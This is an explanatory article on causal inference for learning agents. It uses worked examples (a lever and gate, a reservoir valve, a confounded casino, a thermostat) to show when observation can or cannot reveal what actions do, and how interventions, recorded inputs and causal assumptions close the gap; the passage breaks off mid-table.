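# Why an agent seems to need to act in order to learn what its actions do

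## What an agent must learn about its own actions

In control theory and machine learning, an agent is a system, such as a robot, an animal or a game-playing program, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that may change them. To choose well, an agent has to know what each available action would do. A familiar argument holds that it can learn this only by acting, because watching shows which events occur together but not which ones cause the others. How far this argument holds depends on what exactly the agent has to learn.

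Suppose a robot faces a lever it has never used, next to a gate. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here is whether the gate is open or closed. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as pull the lever or wait. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "pull whenever the gate is closed". The gate sometimes sticks, so the robot can't be certain what an action will do. It needs to learn *transition probabilities*, where p(s'|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s' if the robot takes action a in the current state s. If pulling the lever opens a closed gate four times in five, p(open|closed, pull) is 0.8.

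Together, these numbers describe a controllable Markov chain. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (Loxley, 2025) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of controls (the control theorist's word for actions) and, for every control, a table giving the chance of each next state from each current state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. The robot has two tables, one for pulling and one for waiting, with two rows each. Each row sums to one, which leaves four numbers to learn. With n states and m controls, there are m·n·(n−1) numbers to learn.

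In the simplest case, learning such a table is a matter of counting. Loxley's estimate for a move from i to j under control u is

(F_uij + α) / Σ_j' (F_uij' + α),

where F_uij is the number of times the agent has seen that move and α is a small constant that works like a few imaginary earlier trials. With α = 1, a robot that has pulled ten times at a closed gate and seen it open eight times estimates 9/12, or 0.75. A row that it has never tried stays at the even split of 0.5, however well it knows the others. (Which controls to try first, when some states have no way out, is Loxley's main subject and comes up later.)

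The *controllable dynamics* of an environment are the changes in it that depend on the agent's actions, and tables like these describe them. If the rows for pulling and waiting are the same, the robot's choice between them does not affect what the gate does next.

### The lever, the arm and their reach

The table for "pull" runs together things that the robot could know separately. How the gate responds to a physical input, so much force downwards on the handle, is a fact about the lever, and it is the same fact for anyone who supplies the force. What physical input the robot's own command produces is a fact about the robot. Its software sends a signal to the motors, and then the gripper may slip or the arm may prove too weak. Write c for the command and x for the physical input, and the two facts combine as

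p(s'|s,c) = Σ_x p(x|s,c) · p(s'|s,x),

provided that the command affects the gate only through x and that nothing hidden influences both x and the gate. Suppose the grip holds on 70% of attempts, a real pull opens the gate 90% of the time, and a slip never does. The command then opens the gate 63% of the time. Fit a gripper that holds on 95% of attempts and the figure rises to 85.5%, with the same lever.

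The same distinction arises in drug trials. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (Lattimore and Ong, 2018) points out that patients who fail to take their pills bias an estimate of what the drug does, but not an estimate of what prescribing it does. A robot that will only ever issue this one command, with this one arm, can likewise use the combined estimate. It needs the two parts separately to adapt to a new arm or learn from someone else's.

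For most learning agents, learning which commands carry out an action is harder than the example of a slipping gripper suggests. Lansdell (2020) observes in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* that an agent's available actions are usually movements of its own body. The agent has no single command for changing the position of a lever, so it has to discover which sequence of movements does this.

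An agent also has to discover which parts of the world respond to its actions. A camera image of the workshop changes when the robot moves the gate, but also when a cloud passes or the camera shakes. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) describes a chain in which the agent's action and uncontrolled sources of change together alter the physical state, which then alters the image. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), an early proposal for separating these sources of change, had the agent search for features of its surroundings that some policy can change without changing the others. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a world model (a learned model that predicts what happens next) that splits the state into a part the actions influence and a part that changes on its own, and plans with only the influenced part.

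Things an agent cannot affect can still correlate strongly with its actions. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) defines the agent's "Causal Sphere of Influence" as the parts of its observation whose later distribution changes when an action is forced to a chosen value. The paper then constructs a case in which a hidden factor C drives both the agent's action, a = C + noise, and a distractor, d = C + noise, which the action never affects. The action does affect s' = βa + noise. If C has a variance of 1, the noise in a and in d has a variance of 0.1 each, the noise in s' has a variance of 2, and β is 1, then the action correlates at about 0.91 with the distractor and at about 0.60 with s'. An agent that looked for what it controls by picking the strongest correlation would therefore pick the distractor.

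To address this, Liu and colleagues replace the agent's usual actions with random ones for a while, which breaks the actions' link to C, and check which parts of the observation behave differently. In a simulated running task with the hardest of three levels of distraction, a learner that received only the parts passing this test scored 436. It scored 63 on the full observation and 33 on parts selected using a measure of statistical dependence. At the easiest level, the filter didn't help; the learner scored 429 with it and 508 without it. So the problem is serious when there are many well-disguised distractors, but otherwise an ordinary learner performs adequately.

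### Seeing an action and setting it

Causal inference has its own notation for distinguishing what accompanies an action from what the action causes. The notation starts from the *structural causal model*, which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use to describe any environment an agent might enter. The model lists variables, gives a rule for computing each one from other variables and from background factors outside the model, and specifies a probability distribution over those factors. The rules work in only one direction, so if the lever's position determines the gate's, moving the gate by hand does not move the lever.

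Suppose the workshop lever is a dummy. A bell that the robot cannot hear rings on one morning in ten. When it rings, a worker pulls the lever out of habit and a motor opens the gate. The model has two rules, lever ← bell and gate ← bell, so a robot that watches will see the gate open every time the worker pulls the lever. The bell is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the action and its apparent outcome.

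The *do-operator*, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, expresses what would happen if the robot pulled the lever itself. To work out do(lever = pulled), we replace the lever's rule in the model with the value "pulled" and leave every other rule unchanged. The bell still controls the gate, so P(open | do(pulled)) is 0.1, the same as if the robot had stayed in its corner, while P(open | pulled) is 1. Setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, is called an *intervention*.

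The gap can be large enough to reverse a decision. In a hypothetical clinic described by Bareinboim and colleagues, the physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of the patients and treatment 1 to the rest. Age is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the learner can't observe it. Patients recover on treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ. If Δ = 0.2, nobody on treatment 0 recovers in the records, since all of them are above 0.8, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 do. But 40% of patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, compared with 20% if everyone received treatment 1, so a learner who relied on the records would choose the worse treatment.

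Conditioning on the state s in p(s'|s,a) corrects for this only if the state includes the confounder. The same paper describes a shop where the stock is either full or empty and the manager either orders or does not. A hidden factor, present on 90% of days, affects both the manager's order and the next day's stock. When the shelf is empty and the manager places no order, the chance of a full shelf the next day is 0.1. If the learner blocks the order on an empty-shelf day, the chance is 0.82.

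In this contrived example, the manager always orders for an empty shelf when the hidden factor is present, so if the manager chooses not to order for an empty shelf, the factor must be absent. Blocking the order gives no evidence about the factor, so its probability stays at 90%. Without an order, an empty shelf fills when exactly one of two factors is present, the hidden one or an independent demand factor with a probability of 10%. If the order is blocked, an empty shelf therefore fills with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

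That figure stays at 0.82 under any policy that chooses orders based only on the stock, so it is the one a planner can use. Controllable dynamics are the probabilities p(s'|s,do(a)). Textbooks usually omit the do and write p(s'|s,a). Bareinboim and colleagues note that the standard Markov decision process, which is a controllable Markov chain with rewards added, can encode a table learned by watching as well as one learned by intervening. A learner therefore cannot tell from the formalism whether it has the wrong table.

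Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining, and the two tables belong to different levels. At the level of seeing, an onlooker asks what a car's hard braking indicates about the road ahead. At the level of doing, the driver asks whether braking hard will avoid an accident. At the level of imagining, someone asks afterwards whether the braking prevented an accident that did not happen. According to *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), knowledge at a higher level answers questions at the levels below it, but knowledge at a lower level generally does not answer questions at the levels above. The next section gives the proof for seeing and doing. An agent that wants to control something needs knowledge at the level of doing.

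### Who has to do the intervening

None of this settles who must intervene. Two claims often appear together here. The *weak claim* is that learning the effects of actions requires either data in which someone intervened or causal assumptions that stand in for such data. The *strong claim* is that an agent can learn the effects of its own actions only by taking them itself.

Suppose a technician tosses a coin every morning, pulls the lever on heads, leaves it alone on tails, and records what the gate does. After a hundred mornings, the logbook shows that the gate opened on 5 of the 50 heads and 5 of the 50 tails. The robot reads the logbook and correctly concludes, without having moved, that the lever does nothing. This is consistent with the weak claim, because the technician intervened, but it shows that the strong claim is false, at least about the lever. The robot does have to know that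 a coin decided when the lever was pulled, because the figures alone don't show this.

Some definitions obscure this possibility. For Lattimore and Ong, data are observational when "the learning agent does not control the action" it is trying to learn about. That definition makes the logbook observational and the two claims equivalent. It is clearer to separate how the variable of interest was set from whether the learner produced the data. Data are *interventional* if someone, whether the learner or anybody else, set the variable independently of its usual causes, and *observational* if nobody did. Data are *passive* if the learner did not produce them by its own actions. The logbook is therefore both passive and interventional.

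Lansdell ran an experiment close to the logbook case. Three lights flash in one of two causal patterns. In a chain, the first light triggers the second and the second triggers the third. In a fork, the first triggers both, the third after a longer delay. The two patterns look almost the same when nothing interferes, so a neural network rewarded for naming the right one lacked the information to do it. But if something outside switches on the second light, the third follows only in the chain. Networks learned the task within a few thousand trials when they could flip the lights themselves, and also when they only watched flips they had not chosen, as long as each flip was marked. This is a toy problem, but the results fit the weak claim and contradict the strong one.

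A person can learn what an action would do even when no one acts. In Lansdell's example, a broom slides down a wall, hits a switch and turns on the light, and a person who sees this knows how to turn on the light. According to Lansdell, the philosopher James Woodward thinks that other animals lack this ability. Some learn causal relations only as they apply to themselves, while others also learn by reproducing what another animal does. If he is right, the strong claim that an agent must act to learn what its actions do may be true of some learners and false of others, depending on what they can learn from events that don't involve their own actions.

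The strong claim looks better in one case, when an agent must learn what its own movements do. In Lansdell's harder test, an agent watches for 20 steps as a white object drifts among three buttons, one of which opens a door. The agent then has 10 steps to get out, too few to try the buttons in turn. It learned to head for the right button on a high proportion of trials, so watching had taught it which button worked in that room. But this took about 200,000 training trials, and in each one the agent also moved about and saw where its moves took it. The technician's logbook has the same limit, since it covers the lever but not the robot's own gripper, although test records from an identical gripper might fill that gap too.

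## Why watching leaves the effect of an action undetermined

Two models of a system can make the same predictions about everything an onlooker will ever record but different predictions about what an action would do. Collecting more records therefore doesn't show which model is right. A single hidden condition is enough to produce such a pair.

### Two models for one logbook

A reservoir takes its water from a river through a valve. The river is high (U = 1) on half of all days and low (U = 0) on the rest. Each morning an operator looks at the river. She opens the valve (A = 1) on 90% of high days and leaves it closed (A = 0) on 90% of low days. In the evening she notes whether the reservoir is full (Y = 1). Her logbook records the valve and the reservoir but not the river. A robot that will soon take over the valve has only the logbook to learn from.

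In the *valve model*, the reservoir fills with probability 0.9 if the valve is open and 0.1 if it is closed, regardless of the river. In the *river model*, the reservoir fills exactly when the river is high, regardless of the valve.

| Valve | Reservoir | Share of days, valve model | Share of days, river model |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | full | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| open | not full | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
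| closed | full | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| closed | not full | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

The two columns match, but their numbers mean different things. For the top row, the valve model assumes that the valve is open on half the days and that an open valve fills the reservoir nine times in ten. The river model assumes that the river is high on half the days and that the operator opens the valve on nine in ten of those days.

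The models part ways once the robot sets the valve without regard to the river. Shu (2021), in *Causal Channels*, studies this arrangement of one hidden condition, one action and one outcome. The chance of an outcome when someone sets the action is

P(Y|do(A=a)) = Σ_u P(u) · P(Y|a,u),

whereas the logbook gives

P(Y|A=a) = Σ_u P(u|a) · P(Y|a,u).

The calculations for watching and for acting differ only in the weights they give to high-river and low-river days. In the river model, 90% of the logbook's open-valve days are high-river days, so the reservoir is full on 90% of them. If the robot opens the valve, the river is still high on only half the days, so the reservoir fills half the time. It also fills half the time if the robot keeps the valve closed. The effect of opening the valve is the difference between those two chances, which is 0. In the valve model, the effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

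Intermediate effects also fit the logbook. If the reservoir follows the valve model on a random fraction w of days and the river model on the others, the logbook stays the same and the effect is 0.8w. Statisticians call an effect *identifiable* if unlimited data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. The effect of this valve is not identifiable from the logbook alone.

### What the logbook can rule out

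The logbook does rule out some answers. The economist Charles Manski worked out what limits such records place on an effect when the learner assumes nothing about hidden conditions. Calculating his bounds requires only the four shares in the table.

We can bound how often the reservoir would be full if the robot opened the valve every day by splitting the days according to what the operator did. She opened the valve on half of the days, and on 0.45 of all days it was open and the reservoir was full. On the other half she kept it closed, so we don't know whether the reservoir would have been full if she had opened it. It could have been full on none of those days or on all of them, so P(Y=1|do(A=1)) lies between 0.45 and 0.95. The valve was closed and the reservoir full on 0.05 of all days, so by the same reasoning P(Y=1|do(A=0)) lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The effect is the difference between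 these two probabilities, so it is at least 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and at most 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

So opening the valve might help a great deal, do nothing or do slight harm. Without the logbook, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The logbook halves that range, as would a record of any action and outcome with two values each. The lower limit is always minus the share of days on which the action and outcome don't match (open but not full, or closed but full), and the upper limit is the share on which they match. The range therefore always includes zero. Without further assumptions, no record of this kind can establish that the action has any effect, however long the record or strong the correlation.

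The range for each setting of the valve is as wide as the share of days on which the operator chose the other setting. If she had opened the valve on 99 days in 100, the logbook would narrow the result of always opening it to a range 0.01 wide, but the range for always closing it would be 0.99 wide. Someone who only watches can therefore learn what happens if a habit continues, but very little about what would happen if it changed.

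Setting the valve by coin flip separates the two models quickly. If the coin comes up "open" on ten of 20 mornings, the reservoir should be full on about nine of the ten open days and one of the ten closed days under the valve model, and on about five of each under the river model. One simple rule is to pick the valve model if valve and reservoir agree on 15 or more days, and the river model otherwise. This rule is wrong about 2% of the time if the river model is true and about 1% of the time if the valve model is true. No number of further entries by the operator would change the odds between the models.

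### The causal hierarchy theorem

The reservoir is an instance of a general result, the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Bareinboim and three co-authors published in 2020. For almost all structural causal models, even unlimited data from one of Pearl's levels (seeing, doing and imagining) do not determine the answers to questions at the next level up.

The reservoir can illustrate the technical meaning of "almost all". Each day can be classified by what the operator does and how the reservoir would respond to each valve setting. Two possible actions and four possible responses (full either way, full only if open, full only if closed, full neither way) make eight kinds of day. A model gives each kind a probability, and because the probabilities sum to one, there are seven free numbers. Watching fixes three of them. A randomised trial fixes two more, the chance of a full reservoir under each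 setting. The last two remain undetermined and concern the level of imagining, for example whether a reservoir that filled with the valve open would also have filled with it closed.

A model is therefore a point in a seven-dimensional space. The exceptions to the theorem have *measure zero* in this space, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception, just as a dart has zero chance of landing exactly on a line of no thickness. One exception that does exist is a system without any randomness, where experiments also settle the questions at the level of imagining.

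*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that if the learner excludes no models in advance, watching never determines the effects of all possible interventions in any system. For two-valued actions and outcomes, this already follows from Manski's bounds, because the range of possible effects is always exactly 1 wide. Exceptions exist only at the step from doing to imagining, where knowing the effects of interventions almost never determines what would have happened under a different action.

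Ibeling and Icard's version of the theorem also concerns the step from doing to imagining, but it replaces "measure zero" with a notion of smallness from topology. A set is *nowhere dense* if every open region contains a smaller open region with no point of the set in it, and a set is *meager* if it is a union of countably many such sets. The models in which experimental results answer every question about what would have happened form a meager set. This adds to the original theorem because of a known link between topology and testing. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if there are tests that, as data accumulate, accept it with a probability approaching 1 when it is true, while keeping the chance of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit. The verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets, and a meager set here contains no open set except the empty one. So nobody can verify, even by experiment,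 an assumption strong enough to let experimental results answer all such questions.

Suppose a randomised trial finds that half of the patients given a drug recover, as do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cause a tenth of patients to recover and prevent another tenth from recovering. The trial would give the same figures either way. Acting therefore can't always show how an action affects each individual either, although an agent that only wants to control its surroundings can usually manage with what it learns by acting.

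### The same gap in a transition table

An agent that acts repeatedly can face this problem in any row of its transition table. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any Markov decision process in which hidden factors may influence both the actions and their results, there is another with the same transition probabilities and average rewards under observation but different probabilities and rewards under intervention.

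Their illustration is again the shop, where an empty shelf without an order fills with probability 0.1 in the records and 0.82 if a learner blocks the order. On watched days with an order the figure is also 0.1, and if a learner forces an order it is 0.18. In the rival model, orders have no influence on an empty shelf, which fills with probability 0.1 whether the learner watches, blocks or forces. An onlooker who sees 0.1 in both rows of the records cannot tell which shop it is in. (As printed, the rival's equation fails to match the records for a full shelf with no order. The match is complete if the next day's shelf depends on whether it was full and the manager ordered, with the same random demand as before.)

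The mistake would be expensive. The hidden factor also affects profit, and in the records the shop makes a profit on 10% of days whatever the stock and whatever the manager orders. A planner that trusted those figures would have no reason to prefer one rule to another. Yet a learner that ordered only when the shelf was full would make a profit on 82% of days, and one that ordered only when it was empty would do so on 18%. (This is the reverse of sensible shopkeeping because the hidden factor usually inverts the result.)

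Bareinboim and colleagues also prove the reverse, that data from forced and blocked orders alone do not determine what an onlooker would see, because they contain no information about the manager's habits. A learner with both kinds of data can tell that something hidden influences both the manager and the shelf, because the two kinds give different figures, 0.1 and 0.82, for the same stock and the same order.

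### Assumptions that can replace an intervention

The theorem applies to a learner that starts without causal knowledge. Ibeling and Icard quote an old slogan, "no causes in, no causes out". With some causal knowledge, watching can be enough. If the logbook had also recorded the river, and nothing else influenced both valve and reservoir, the robot could have learned the valve's effect by comparing days with the same river level. Assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can also make watching enough. Observational data are enough to recover the whole model if no hidden factor influences two variables at once, every effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and the noise does not follow a bell curve.

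Weaker assumptions narrow the range without closing it. Shu measures how closely the hidden condition and the action are tied by taking the joint probability of each combination, subtracting what it would be if the two were independent, and adding up the absolute differences. Call the total δ. The probabilities under intervention then differ from the watched ones, summed over all actions and outcomes, by at most

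δ / min_a P(A=a).

For the reservoir, the joint probabilities of river and valve are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, whereas each would be 0.25 if the two were independent. So δ is 0.8 and the limit is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The river model reaches this limit because each of its four probabilities changes by 0.4 when the robot takes over.

Suppose an engineer could confirm that the river was the only hidden condition and that the operator's choice matched it on just 60% of days. Then δ would be 0.2 and the limit 0.4. Any change in the chance that the reservoir is full comes with an equal and opposite change in the chance that it isn't, so the two chances that make up the effect could shift by at most 0.2 in total. The effect would therefore be at least 0.6, and the robot could be sure that the valve works from the same logbook and this extra fact.

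Another of Shu's results relies on the hidden condition having few possible values. Suppose a dial has ten settings, all equally common in the records, and there are ten possible outcomes, one matching each setting. If the only hidden condition has two values, and each setting is followed by its matching outcome more than 20% of the time, the dial must have some effect. A two-valued condition can't carry enough information to match outcomes to settings that often on its own.

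The robot cannot get such assumptions from the logbook, because the valve model and the river model predict the same entries. The assumptions have to come from someone's knowledge of how the operator decides or where the pipes run. The weak claim therefore allows for causal assumptions alongside interventions.

The theorem also has no bearing on who gathers the data, because its levels classify probability distributions, not learners. The reservoir example therefore supports the weak claim but not the strong one. An action also doesn't count as an intervention just because the learner performed it. This matters most when the action responds to what the learner senses.

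### Agents trained to watch and agents trained to intervene

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an early study from DeepMind, compared agents that could only watch with agents that could act. It used networks of five variables, each the sum of its causes, some counted negatively, plus a little noise. One variable that had no causes was always hidden. In every episode the agent met a new network and had four steps to gather information about it. The environment then set one variable to −5, and the agent picked a visible variable and received its value as a reward. To do well, the agent had to know which variables would rise when the environment lowered that one.

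The agents were recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from step to step. The researchers trained them on a huge number of episodes, then froze their weights and tested them on 408 causal networks of kinds that had not come up in training. Intervening agents could set a variable to 5 at each step and see the values of the others. Observing agents could choose a variable and see a sample in which it happened to equal 5, with its usual causes still acting on it.

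Across all the test networks, the intervening agents did only slightly better than the observing agents, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The difference was clear (p = 10⁻⁵) when the hidden variable confounded the variable in the quiz, as theory predicts. In the other cases, the observing agents could often work out effects from what they saw. They beat a benchmark that based its choices only on the exact correlations in the network (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵). They had this advantage only when the variable in the quiz had causes of its own, because otherwise seeing it at −5 supports the same predictions as setting it to −5.

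Two features of the experiment helped the observing agents. First, they saw samples in which a variable had the value 5. For a variable without causes, that is 50 standard deviations from the average, so a real onlooker would never see it in a lifetime. Agents that received ordinary samples did worse. Second, the training included interventions. Every quiz reward came from a network in which the environment had just set a variable, so even the observing agents had practised on the results of interventions in many other networks. They could have learned general lessons there, such as that forcing a variable leaves its causes unchanged, and applied them to each new network. Because the agents inferred effects in networks where they had never intervened, their success is evidence against the strong claim, but it is not evidence against the weak one.

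Lansdell's experiment with three lights supported the same conclusion a year later. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) consider all the models that fit the observations perfectly and find the two that disagree on the largest share of possible interventions. Whatever method an observing learner uses, its worst-case expected error is at least half that share. Similarly, if the robot at the reservoir has to name a single effect, its answer will be off by at least 0.4 under the valve model, the river model or both.

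Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink always went with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit in a picture, the classifiers' answers differed from shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which colour-based labels differed from shape-based ones. The researchers could not have told from the perfect scores on observed pictures which of the two features the networks were using.

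To settle such questions, the same team starts from a list of candidate models that fit the observations. Their procedure finds an intervention for which two candidates predict different results, carries it out and removes every candidate whose prediction was wrong. It stops when no intervention below a set cost would distinguish between the remaining candidates. If the true model was on the list, all the remaining candidates now match its predictions for every intervention below that cost, including untried ones. For the digit classifiers, this took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. A version that chose interventions at random reached equally correct conclusions when the list included the true model, so choosing them carefully only makes the process more efficient.

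If the list of candidates omits the true one, the guarantee can fail without warning. Khanzadeh and colleagues produced such failures with networks that bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

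## When an agent's own action works as an experiment

An agent rarely picks its actions at random. It responds to what it senses, just as the reservoir operator responded to the river, and her responses made the logbook misleading. An agent that learns from its own actions can usually avoid this problem by recording whatever it responded to.

Suppose the robot has taken over the valve. It can't see the river, but a gauge upstream reads "high" or "low" and is right on 80% of days. The robot opens the valve on 90% of the days with a high reading and 10% of the days with a low one, using a random number to decide. Suppose also that the river model is true, so the valve does nothing. If the robot remembers only the valve and the reservoir, it will find the reservoir full on 74% of open-valve days and 26% of closed-valve days, and wrongly conclude that opening the valve helps a great deal. If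 it also remembers the gauge reading, it will see that the reservoir fills on 80% of days after a high reading and 20% of days after a low one, whether the valve is open or closed. This works even if the gauge is inaccurate, as long as the robot remembers the reading.

The general argument is short. Write h for everything the agent retains, including its current observation, and u for the hidden causes. The agent's choice depends on h and perhaps on a random number that has nothing to do with the environment. Once h is fixed, only the random number can still change the action, so the action carries no further information about the hidden causes, and P(u|h,a) = P(u|h). (A model trained by imitation can get this wrong and treat its own action as evidence.) It follows that

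P(s'|h,a) = Σ_u P(u|h,a) · P(s'|h,a,u) = Σ_u P(u|h) · P(s'|h,a,u) = P(s'|h,do(a)).

In the operator's logbook, high-river and low-river days had different weights for watching than for acting. Here the weights are the same, so what the agent sees after its action is what the action does.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a version of this for any policy that takes only observed inputs. The records that such a policy generates are free of hidden confounding, even if other people's records of the same system are not. So the agent can use its records to evaluate policies it has never followed. It weights each outcome by the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy would have. To estimate what would happen if it always opened the valve, the robot counts each open-valve day after a high reading 1/0.9 times and each one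 after a low reading ten times. This gives the correct estimate that the reservoir would be full on half of all days. Because the calculation divides by the old policy's probability of taking the action, it fails for any action that the agent never takes in a given situation.

A randomised trial is the special case in which h does not influence the choice. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed randomising because farmers tended to put pesticide on their best land, which made the pesticide look more effective than it was. Assigning it to plots at random removed the link between pesticide use and land quality.

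Much of the theory of trial and error concerns *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) writes each arm as an intervention, do(x). In *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026), an algorithm for finding the best arm keeps its guarantees even if a hidden factor would affect both the arm and the reward without an intervention.

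### When something hidden affects the choice

The argument fails if something outside h affects what the agent chooses. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary casino that has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Gamblers' choice of machine depends, without their realising it, on whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The casino knows this and adjusts the chance of winning accordingly. The four situations in the table are equally common.

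| Gambler | Lights | Machine the gambler tends to choose | Chance of winning on it | Chance of winning on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| sober | blinking | M2 | 10% | 50% |
| drunk | off | M2 | 20% | 40% |
| drunk | blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors recruit players and send each to a machine at random. They find that both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time. A gambler who learned only from his own impulsive plays would therefore misjudge the effect of playing a machine, even though he pulled every lever himself.

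If he randomises, he learns the correct average of 30%, but he still plays badly. Standard bandit algorithms find the machines tied and do no better than a coin flip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the losses of one such algorithm, Thompson sampling, grow in proportion to the number of plays. (Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, judging by the results so far.)

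Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose that the gambler stop just before pulling a lever, note which machine he was about to play, and only then decide. His inclination then becomes part of h. It contains all the influence that drink and the blinking lights had on his choice, even though he can't tell from it whether he is drunk or the lights are blinking. If he then randomises separately for each inclination, he will find that the machine he was about to play pays out 15% of the time and the other one 45%, so he should always switch.

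With two machines, he could work this out without any new trials. Half of the players are inclined to play M1, and they win on it 15% of the time. The other half are inclined to play M2, and they would win on M1 at some unknown rate q. The inspectors' 30% for M1 is the average over both groups, so 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, and q is 0.45. This calculation needs data from both watching and intervening.

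In simulations with 1,000 plays per round, ordinary Thompson sampling won about 150 fewer plays per round than a player who could see both hidden factors, as expected from winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. A version that treated the inclination as an extra observation won only about 11 fewer, and one that also knew from the start how often gamblers win when they follow their inclination won about one fewer. Most of the improvement therefore came from recording the inclination, though the data from watching gamblers saved some trials.

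The casino's two machines are equally good on average, so confounding doesn't lead the impulsive gambler to prefer the wrong one. With a second set of payouts, confounding makes M1 look better than M2 when it is slightly worse. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, but under random assignment they win 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2. Going against the inclination is again best and wins 45% of the time.

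How often this matters depends on the agent. If a program computes its choices from logged inputs, its records contain everything that influenced them, unless it discards some of those inputs or a person sometimes overrides it. People often can't say what influenced them, so it helps to record what they were inclined to do. But the remedy also requires sometimes acting against that inclination, and *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical in a clinic.

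### When the agent does not know what it did

The same paper replaces the casino with a clinic where rich patients always take a treatment and are healthier anyway, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. Suppose, for illustration, that half the patients are rich, that 80% of rich and 40% of poor patients recover whether or not they take the treatment, and that the doctor prescribes by tossing a coin. Patients with and without a prescription recover equally often, at 60%. But 67% of those who take the treatment recover, compared with 40% of those who don't. The useless treatment looks effective because only the prescriptions were random, and rich patients took the treatment even without one.

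A robot whose gripper slips more often when the gate is stuck will likewise misjudge what pulling the lever does, unless it accounts for why the grip failed. A record of who complied can help. In the clinic, anyone who takes the treatment without a prescription must be rich, so the record reveals part of the hidden factor.

Learning what an action does is harder if the agent never finds out which action took place. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (2018) treats the action carried out as a hidden quantity and estimates it along with the other unknowns. A similar question arises in *active inference*, a framework from neuroscience that treats perception, learning and choosing actions as forms of approximate probabilistic inference. Many models of movement assume that the brain keeps a copy of each motor command, called an *efference copy*. Much work on active inference assumes instead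 that an agent has no direct access to its own commands and has to infer what it did from what it observes afterward.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) tested how much worse agents learn when they don't know which actions they took. Ten agents that knew their past actions and ten that didn't were trained in a small T-shaped maze. Each run lasted four time steps and had 64 possible action sequences. All the agents started with random beliefs about what each action did. After a run, an agent that didn't know its actions worked out how well each possible sequence would explain the tiles it had visited, and updated its transition table accordingly. All ten of these agents reached the goal consistently from the 36th run, compared with the 33rd for those that knew their actions. The two groups learned nearly identical tables. On a grid of nine tiles with 256 possible sequences,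 the two groups first reached a 100% success rate one run apart. Both did worse afterwards, and the success rate fell further at times among the agents that didn't know their actions.

These results show that an agent can learn what its actions do without directly recording which actions it took, but the mazes made the inference easy. Each action had only one possible result, and the agents could always see which tile they were on. They also chose their actions using the same beliefs about sequences that they later revised, so they had an indirect clue to what they had done.

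When outcomes are less predictable, errors about past actions distort what the agent learns. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 90% of the time and waiting opens it 10% of the time. A robot does each equally often but records 30% of its actions wrongly, at random. In its records, the gate will open after 66% of pulls and 34% of waits, so pulling will appear to raise the chance of opening by 32 percentage points instead of 80, however much data the robot collects. Inferring actions from their outcomes can also create an effect where there is none. If the robot assumes that it pulled whenever the gate opened and waited whenever the gate stayed shut, even a lever that does nothing will appear to work perfectly.

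### When the action is a fixed function of the state

An agent that always does the same thing in the same state can fail to learn what its actions do, even if it remembers everything and knows exactly what it did. Control engineers meet this problem in *closed-loop identification*, which means learning about a machine while an automatic controller is running it.

Let y(t) be how far the temperature of a room is above its target at step t, and let u(t) be the setting of a heating and cooling unit. The temperature follows

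y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise,

where a is the share of the deviation that persists if the unit is off and b is how strongly the unit changes the temperature. The controller always sets u = −0.5·y. Substituting this into the equation gives

y(t+1) = (a − 0.5b)·y(t) + noise.

The data can therefore determine only the value of a − 0.5b. If this is 0.5, all the systems in the table below fit the data equally well, but they behave very differently if somebody turns the unit off when the deviation is 1.

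| a | b | a − 0.5b | Deviation ten steps later, ignoring noise |
|---|---|---|---|
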